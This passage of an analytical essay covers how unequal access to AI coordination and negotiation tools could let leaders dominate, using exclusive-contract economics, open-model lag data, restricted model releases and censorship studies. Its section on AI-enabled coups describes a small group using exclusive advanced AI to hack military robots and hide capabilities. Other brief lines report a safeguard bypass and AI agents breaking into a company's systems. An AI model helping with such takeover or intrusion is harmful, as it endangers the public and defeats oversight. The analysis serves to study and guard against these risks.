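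But swapping the parties won't reveal whether the tool favors a particular outcome, such as speed cameras, regardless of who supports it. To detect that, the auditor also has to change how many people support each option and see whether the drafts change to match. The audit is only useful if the tool's owner then runs the same version in real disputes, which the parties could check by comparing digital fingerprints of the software.

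Another approach gives the mediator less to write. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies ways to select a few of the participants' own opinions instead of summarising them all, so that each selected opinion represents about the same number of people. If the system selected the nurse's sentence about her sleep, it would reach her neighbours unchanged. This suits the early stages of a discussion better than the end, when somebody still has to draft the agreement.

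A right to reject the result protects people from terms they can see are bad for them. It does little against hidden steering, because people who like a draft have no reason to reject it. Adding a right to propose alternatives would help, because any household could then put the camera to a vote. Rejections should also be secret. In Kydd's model, a party may accept a mediator who is biased against it because refusing would make it look weak. The nurse might likewise sign to avoid being known as the neighbour who blocked the agreement.

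## Does it matter who gets the tools first?

People sometimes sign a bad agreement because they expect everyone else to sign it anyway. A seller can profit from that expectation if it reaches its customers before they can organise. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how a monopolist could use this expectation to keep out a rival at almost no cost. In one example, the rival needs 15 of 100 customers to survive, so the monopolist only has to sign up 86.

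A smaller version has three buyers and one incumbent seller. A rival would enter and push prices down, but it can cover its costs only by selling to at least two of the three buyers. If it stays out, each buyer loses 9 and the incumbent gains 21. The incumbent offers to pay the buyers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from anyone else.

The incumbent can profit from exclusion even though it costs the three buyers 27 in total and earns the incumbent only 21. The rival needs two customers, so the incumbent can keep it out by signing two buyers for a total of 18. Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school concluded that courts should ignore such contracts, because a buyer would want at least 9 to sign and the incumbent earns only 7 per buyer. Their reasoning is correct if the rival can survive with one customer, because any buyer could then bring it in by refusing to sign.

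The incumbent can do even better by approaching the buyers one at a time. The first buyer knows that if it refuses, the incumbent can pay the other two 9 each and still keep 3. The rival will stay out either way, so the first buyer signs for almost nothing. The second buyer knows that the incumbent now needs only one more signature and would pay the third buyer 9 for it. So the second buyer also signs for almost nothing, and the incumbent keeps nearly all of the 21.

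The buyers could promise each other to refuse, but the incumbent could then offer two of them 10 each and keep 1. Each of the two would gain 1 by breaking its promise. If all three can bind themselves to sign together or not at all, they demand 27 and the incumbent gives up. If only two can bind themselves, which is again partial coordination, they can sell their signatures for between 18 and 21 and leave the third buyer with a loss of 9.

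| What the buyers can do | Incumbent pays | Incumbent keeps | Buyers' total loss after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide one at a time | Almost 0 | Almost 21 | Almost 27 |
| Promise to refuse, without binding themselves | About 18 | About 3 | About 9 |
| Two bind themselves together | 18 to 21 | 0 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| All three bind themselves together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of the original analysis in 2000. They showed that an incumbent gains by offering different buyers different terms, and gains more by approaching them one at a time. Rasmusen and colleagues (2000) accepted the correction in a reply, but stressed that exclusion is profitable only under "certain limited conditions", including that a rival can't operate below a minimum size.

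In laboratory experiments, a seller who goes first has an advantage, but a smaller one than the model predicts. Landeo and Spier, in a paper also called *Naked Exclusion*, found that when buyers could talk beforehand, exclusive contracts were less effective and sellers had to offer better terms, even though the buyers' promises weren't binding. Exclusion became more common again when sellers could treat buyers differently. Boone, Müller and Suetens, in *Naked Exclusion in the Lab*, found that incumbents who made their offers in sequence succeeded more often than those who made them all at once. But they had to pay a substantial amount, because real buyers were more likely to sign the more they were offered.

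### From buyers to states

Suppose the incumbent is a leading power that runs an AI system for negotiating and monitoring trade agreements, and the buyers are three smaller states. The smaller states could build their own system, but it would be worth the cost only if at least two of them used it. The leader offers each state a reward for using only the leader's system. The leader doesn't have to threaten anyone, as with Gruber's go-it-alone power.

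AI delegates would suit this strategy well because the leader could use them to negotiate with every state separately, tailor each offer and give each government three days to answer. Rasmusen and colleagues mention such "exploding offers" as a way to stop customers from consulting each other. The same tools could help the smaller states find a common position quickly and agree on a penalty for any state that signs alone. Members of the European Union already have this kind of protection in trade, because no member can sign its own tariff deal with an outside power.

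The analogy is imperfect. A court can hold a company to its contract, but a state can usually leave a treaty, as the United States and Russia left Open Skies. The leader would therefore need something else to keep the smaller states in, such as years of records that they can't move to another system. The leader can also punish states that refuse to sign, which the incumbent in the model can't do, so the model may understate the leader's power. But the leader may also offer military protection worth more than the 9 that a state gives up, in which case signing would leave the state better off.

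The exclusive-contract model also fits shared systems, such as mediators, much better than it fits AI delegates, because a state can run its own delegate on an open-weight model regardless of what contracts its neighbours sign.

### Three sequences

Suppose that with AI tools, the leader needs eight months to get two states to sign, and the smaller states need three months to agree on a binding pact. Without the tools, neither side makes any progress. The table gives times in months from the day anyone first gets the tools.

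| Who gets the tools first | Leader has two signatures | Smaller states have a pact | Does exclusion succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, by seven months | Month 8 | Month 10 | Yes |
| Leader, by four months | Month 8 | Month 7 | No |
| Everyone at once | Month 8 | Month 3 | No |
| Smaller states, by four months | Month 12 | Month 3 | No |

Here the leader needs eight months to sign two states, and the smaller states need three months to organise, so the leader succeeds only if it gets the tools more than five months before they do. If the leader had enough diplomats and computing power to sign two states in two months, it would win even if everyone got the tools on the same day. To stop it, the smaller states would need to get the tools more than a month before the leader.

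Giving outsiders the tools first helps only if all the outsiders are included. If two of the three smaller states get the tools before the third, those two can pair up, sell their signatures, and leave the third with the loss.

A lead also matters little if the others can easily undo what the leader gained from it. Suppose the leader has a seven-month lead and exclusion earns it 21 a year. It gets its second signature in month 8, and the smaller states organise in month 10. If they can cancel their contracts at once, the leader earns 3.5 over those two months. If the contracts run for ten years and the states can't break them, it earns 210, which is 60 times as much.

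The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made China's formal rank above India hard to reverse, but it couldn't do the same for China's advantage in weapons. The treaty recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a device before 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, while India, which first tested in 1974, still doesn't qualify but has built an arsenal.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed. Four years was a long lead, but turning it into lasting control would have required either Soviet consent or a war.

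### How long is the lead?

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how soon outsiders can get what the leading companies have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the average lag at around three months.

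The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored at the level the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

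These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would then become nearly eight. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them. If a company's staff have a model three months before its customers do, and open-weight developers catch up four months after its release, the staff have a seven-month lead.

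In the example with the three smaller states, a four-month lag would let them organise in time and a seven-month lag would not. The real threshold could be far from five months, because nobody has measured how long either side would need. The tests cover coding, mathematics and hacking, so an open-weight model might be closer to the leaders, or further behind, at negotiating a treaty.

It also matters whether the smaller states need a good tool or the best one. If they only need a tool good enough to draft a binding pact, they get it four months after the leader does, and the leader's advantage ends. But if each side's delegates are trying to outbargain the other's, the leader keeps its advantage, because whenever the smaller states get a better delegate, the leader already has one that is better still.

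### Mythos, Fable and the approved list

In 2026, companies and the US government decided who would get some of the strongest models first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security holes in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme of about 200 organisations it had selected. They included Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

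On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but thought the flaw was minor. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), Amazon and other companies had reportedly raised the alarm, and officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

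Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI announced it would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It had given the partners' details to the authorities, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra more widely but kept its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported.

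Foreign institutions had to wait for Washington. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join Project Glasswing. After the June order, ENISA learned it could no longer have access, while some other members kept Mythos Preview. Opposition came partly from the security industry, where 76 executives, investors and researchers argued in a letter that the ban took strong tools away from defenders, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *U.S. Clears Anthropic Mythos 5 for Limited Release*, which cites Cybersecurity Dive.

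There are good reasons to stagger access to a model that can find security holes. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If Cisco uses that time to fix its equipment, hospitals in Portugal also benefit once they install the update. But attackers can use published fixes too. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

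Project Glasswing's members used their lead to repair software, not to recruit allies, so their experience can't show whether a lead in coordination tools would last. It does show that a government can change the order of access in an afternoon. The approvals also put the US government in a position like the incumbent's, because it could deal with each applicant separately and withdraw approval later. If it had asked for something in return for approval, ENISA would have had to bargain alone.

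### Exclusive access and coups

Exclusive access could be more dangerous within a country than between states. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such systems, rival groups could keep each other in check. A small group that had them alone could develop weapons without human engineers who might inform on it, or take over military robots by hacking them. It wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

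Davidson and colleagues expect access to the most advanced AI models to become more concentrated. Fewer organisations may be able to afford them, and a company whose AI systems improve themselves could pull far ahead of its rivals. It could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for limits on competitors or sabotaging them. Inside a company, managers may restrict dangerous abilities for safety reasons but exempt themselves. Once AI systems do the research, the company also needs fewer human researchers, so fewer people have access to the strongest models. Executives might also hide what the models can do, because when Davidson and colleagues wrote, no law required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

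Coups meet the two conditions for a lead to matter. Signing up two states might take months, but a coup is often over within days, so even a short period of exclusive access could be long enough. A successful coup is also very hard to reverse, especially if the new rulers no longer depend on human soldiers and officials who might turn against them.

So far, the evidence for concentration between companies is mixed. In Epoch's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155 and 160, so four companies had publicly available models of similar strength. The restrictions on Mythos fit the prediction better, because they kept a stronger model from the public for safety reasons. Even if companies competed equally, the people running one of them could still be a danger. All of these scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems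 that existed when the paper appeared.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their strongest AI capabilities with several independent parties and that militaries buy AI from more than one provider. A legislature's auditors and a court's technical advisers could use a dangerous model under supervision at the same time as the executive branch, without the model being published. The number of users is a poor measure of how well sharing protects against domination. More than 100 organisations received Mythos 5 in June, but one government had approved them all and could change the list.

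### Reasons to go second

Access to the tools may matter less than skill in using them. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the Allies had, because it used them better. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies, not by inventing them first. Similarly, the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment knew what the buyers wanted but bargained badly with that knowledge.

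If a foreign ministry needs 18 months to learn to use AI delegates well, getting them four months late is a modest handicap. But early access also gives a ministry more time to practise. A large power may also learn faster than a weaker one, because it can afford more trainers and trial negotiations. If AI systems needed little instruction, skill would matter less and the date of access would matter more.

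A leader may also share its tools to win consent, as Ikenberry's theory of restraint would suggest. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to let civilian aircraft use GPS, the American satellite navigation system, for free. People worldwide came to rely on it. But the United States still controlled the signal, and deliberately made the civilian version less accurate until 2000. European governments built their own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the American one, but it didn't begin service until 2016.

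Sharing can therefore delay a rival as well as reassure allies. In the exclusive-contract model, states that get a good service for free have less reason to pay for another system. Their long-run gain depends on whether the leader can withdraw the service. The leader can't take back an open-weight model that others have downloaded, but ENISA lost its invitation to Project Glasswing when the rules changed.

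Early users also suffer from a new technology's mistakes. In 1952, the British Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two years later, after several crashes, investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue. Other manufacturers learned from the inquiry, and Boeing's 707 later dominated the market. The first government to let AI delegates negotiate a treaty could make a comparable mistake. In Bergemann and colleagues' tests, for example, one model sometimes agreed to sell below its own minimum price.

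Suppose a state gains 21 units by going first if all goes well, but loses 60 if the treaty contains a serious error. If the chance of an error is q, its expected gain is 21(1 − q) − 60q = 21 − 81q, which is positive only if q is below about 26%. An error does the most harm when the agreement is hard to reverse, which is also when a lead is most valuable. A ten-year contract that protected the leader's gains would also bind it to its mistakes, while states that had waited could write a better one.

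## Would equal access be enough to prevent domination?

If everyone got the same tools on the same day, nobody would lose money to a stronger delegate, as people did in Project Deal. But some groups would still gain more than others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually won't, even if it has more to lose in total.

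Suppose a tariff would earn three producers $12 million a year and cost three million customers $18 million. Each producer gains $4 million and each customer loses $6. If a lobbying campaign for the tariff costs $1 million, any one producer would profit even after paying for all of it. No customer would spend more than $6 to stop it, which is too little to have any effect. The customers could pool their money, but a successful campaign would help those who hadn't paid as much as those who had. Each therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Olson found that large groups mostly overcome this by rewarding members, as unions do with insurance, or by compelling them, as governments do with taxes.

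American sugar policy fits the pattern. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that the policy costs consumers between $2.5 and $3.5 billion a year. That is about $7 to $10 a person, too little for most people to notice. But the few thousand farms that benefit have defended the policy for decades.

### Who gains more from cheap organising?

Suppose it costs $8 to find each customer, explain the tariff and agree on what to do. Each customer stands to lose only $6, so organising would not be worthwhile even if nobody tried to free ride. If an AI facilitator cuts the cost to $1, the customers can spend $3 million to save $18 million. The producers save very little, because they could already meet easily. By this reasoning, large groups gain more from the tools because the cost of organising held them back more. Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests already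 find it easier to act together, and that tyrants have tried to stop their subjects from networking for the same reason.

Equal access could still favour the producers once both sides have organised, because they can spend more on using the tools. If one customer in ten gives $1, the customers' campaign has $300,000. The producers could spend $3 million on computing to search for legal arguments and rehearse negotiations thousands of times, and still come out far ahead. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, the customers would win one time in eleven. Forethought also expects tools that need a lot of computing to help wealthy actors by default.

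Small groups are also better at keeping secrets. If each member has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, three producers have a 97% chance of keeping a secret, but 300 campaigners have only a 5% chance. Confidential tools are therefore more useful to the producers.

Which effect is larger depends on how the two sides fight. Easier organising should favour the large group in an election, strike or boycott, where numbers matter most, but the small group keeps its advantage in a long court case, where money matters more. The tools also would not end free riding. An AI system could collect pledges that take effect only once a million customers have signed, so that nobody contributes to a campaign that never starts, but each customer would still prefer to leave the signing to others.

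### Rulers and publics

A government is a small group with a lot at stake, and some governments work hard to keep the public from organising. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Across 85 topic areas, censors targeted posts that might bring people together to act, while even vitriolic criticism of leaders and policies didn't make a post more likely to disappear. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, censors deleted about 80% of posts during events that might lead to collective action, whether the posts were for or against the state, compared with about 10% on other topics.

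Chinese censors could target even friendly gatherings. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013), King gave the example of citizens planning a party to thank city officials. The researchers also submitted their own posts, which showed the same pattern, and set up a social media site in China.

Other researchers dispute how tolerant the censors were. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that the original study didn't account for criticism the government had invited by consulting the public. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival explanation, that the Communist Party bans news that threatens its legitimacy. The original study's posts also date from 2011, and controls have tightened since. But the critics don't deny that Chinese censors treat organising as dangerous. An AI facilitator would be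 of little use to Chinese citizens if the service it ran on had to delete their discussion.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Local security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

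Police buy more facial recognition in places with more unrest, so a simple comparison of places could suggest that the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely for reasons unrelated to police purchases. They found that weather favourable to unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation higher. When police had both AI and cameras, the same increase cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so a general taste for new technology is unlikely to explain the result.

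The estimate for AI alone is imprecise: in its simplest version, it is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level when the researchers allow for differences in population. The researchers also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The study doesn't show what would happen if protesters had equally good tools, because it measured only what the police bought.

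Two of its other findings suggest that the government's advantage could grow. Police departments that bought AI later hired fewer people, and more of the new staff had desk jobs, which leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, and their chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Government spending on repression therefore funded better products, which other governments could buy.

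In more recent cases, both rulers and publics have used widely available tools. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest against China. It seemed to run partly on an open-weight model from Meta, which was available to police and protesters alike. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used the tool.

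That September, Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. Police killed at least 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then used a server on the chat service Discord, with more than 100,000 members, to debate who should lead the country. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won about half of the 7,713 votes in a poll there and became interim prime minister. An ordinary chat service was enough to organise a very large group, but fewer than one in ten members voted. An AI facilitator that interviewed members separately might have gathered the views of many more.

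### What the same tool leaves unequal

Suppose a ride-hailing company and its 10,000 drivers, who are legally independent businesses, negotiate fares through copies of the same AI delegate. A change worth $50 a year to each driver is worth $500,000 to the company. The company can sensibly spend $100,000 on computing to prepare for the talks, while a driver acting alone wouldn't spend more than $50. The drivers could match the company's spending by pooling their money, if they can overcome free riding.

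The company also has a record of every trip each driver accepted or turned down, so its delegate can estimate the lowest fare she will work for. Her delegate can learn only from her own trips. Drivers could pool their records, but they would first have to get them from the company. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to give some drivers more of the data it held about them.

If talks between a driver and a company go badly, the company can block her account, and she loses her income that day. Governments have even more force. A protester's AI delegate might warn her that the police are coming, but it can't stop them from arresting her.

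The law may also allow one side to coordinate and forbid the other. The company can set a single fare for all 10,000 drivers, but if the drivers agree on a minimum fare, they may be breaking antitrust law. Seattle tried to let its drivers bargain together, but in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the city's plan was not exempt from that law. In 2024, Massachusetts voters gave drivers the right to unionise. Without such a right, a tool that helps drivers reach an agreement could get them sued.

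### Four remedies

Forethought wants developers to focus on "defense-favoured" tools, which are more useful for resisting abuse than for committing it. It considers open facilitation fairly safe, as well as "charter tech", which is AI that checks a constitution or a company's rules for ways to abuse them. If everyone has charter tech, citizens can close a loophole before a would-be autocrat uses it, but if only a few people have it, they can exploit the loophole themselves. Confidential deal-making is riskier, which is a reason to develop open facilitation first.

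This order would give large groups time to learn to organise before small ones get better ways to hide. But it would also delay good uses of confidential tools, such as checking an arms agreement without exposing military secrets. Other developers may build the confidential tools anyway, and Forethought expects that somebody will. Open facilitation also isn't safe in countries that jail organisers, where the authorities could use a public record of who said what to choose whom to arrest.

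Governments could pay for AI delegates, as many do for lawyers. Taxes would solve the free-rider problem, and a tenant could then negotiate with a large landlord on more equal terms. If each negotiation cost $2 in computing and 50 million people each had ten a year, the government would pay $1 billion a year. A more serious problem is that people who disagree with the government would depend on it for a tool they need. An official could read a protester's instructions to her delegate or cut off her access. An independent agency could run the service instead, or the government could give people vouchers for a delegate of their choice.

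Public provision also faces the political problem that Olson described. In 2024, the US tax agency launched Direct File, a free online service for filing simple tax returns. Tax software companies lobbied against it. Almost 300,000 people used it in 2025, but each saved only a modest fee. The agency dropped it before the 2026 filing season, and officials cited its cost and low use.

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Buterin assumes that some harmful coalitions will succeed and asks how everyone else can strike back. One answer is to leave and rebuild the captured system without the people who captured it. Users of the Steem blockchain did this in 2020 after the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it and took control of the network with the help of several exchanges. Opponents copied the software and records to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out most of the coins used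 to vote for the takeover. The takeover's backers lost money, which should discourage future attempts.

Copying the software was easy. Buterin thinks the main difficulty is gathering enough legitimacy to get people to move together. An AI facilitator could help by asking every user privately and publishing how many would move. But users can't copy a river, an army or a company's private data, so rebuilding works best for software with public records, or where interoperability lets people keep dealing with their existing partners. Rebuilding also gives whoever designs the copy the power to decide whose property to leave out, which a majority could use against an unpopular minority.

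In a December 2025 essay on the balance of power, Buterin proposed that governments make technology spread. Knowledge used to spread as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart, but companies can now let people use a product without giving them control over it. Governments could require common standards, ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and tax products more heavily the less their makers share. These measures would go further than equal access, because people could modify the tools as well as use them.

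Forced sharing can discourage investment. A company that expects to earn 150 from a tool will spend 100 to develop it, but it won't if immediate sharing cuts the earnings to 90. Delaying sharing by two years might leave the company with earnings of 120, which is enough, but rivals would then be two years behind. Sharing would also spread dangerous abilities. And a government strong enough to make every company share its technology might keep some for itself, so the rule would have to cover the government's own systems.

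### Privacy for plotters and protesters

Other coordination tools, like the matchmaking profiles in Forethought's sketches, can hide plotters if they are private and help the police find dissidents if they are open. Outsiders can't easily avoid this problem by judging groups by their actions. In an example from *Coordination, Good and Bad*, independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10 for a product, and colluding sellers between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either group, so an investigator needs evidence of an agreement, which confidential tools would hide.

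American courts faced the same dilemma over membership lists. In 1928, the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that required groups such as the Ku Klux Klan to give the state their members' names. In 1958, it stopped Alabama from demanding the member list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose known members had faced violence and lost their jobs. The Court distinguished the two cases partly because of the Klan's record of violence.

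A similar rule for AI tools would keep discussions private unless a judge found evidence that a group was planning serious harm. It would protect most dissidents, but it would also protect plotters until somebody informed on them, and by then the tool might have deleted its records. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making large companies keep records of what their delegates say to competitors, while exempting tenants' groups and small campaigns. But a coup may start with fewer people than a tenants' group has, so the exemption might cover plotters too. Neither rule would protect dissidents where judges can't refuse the government.
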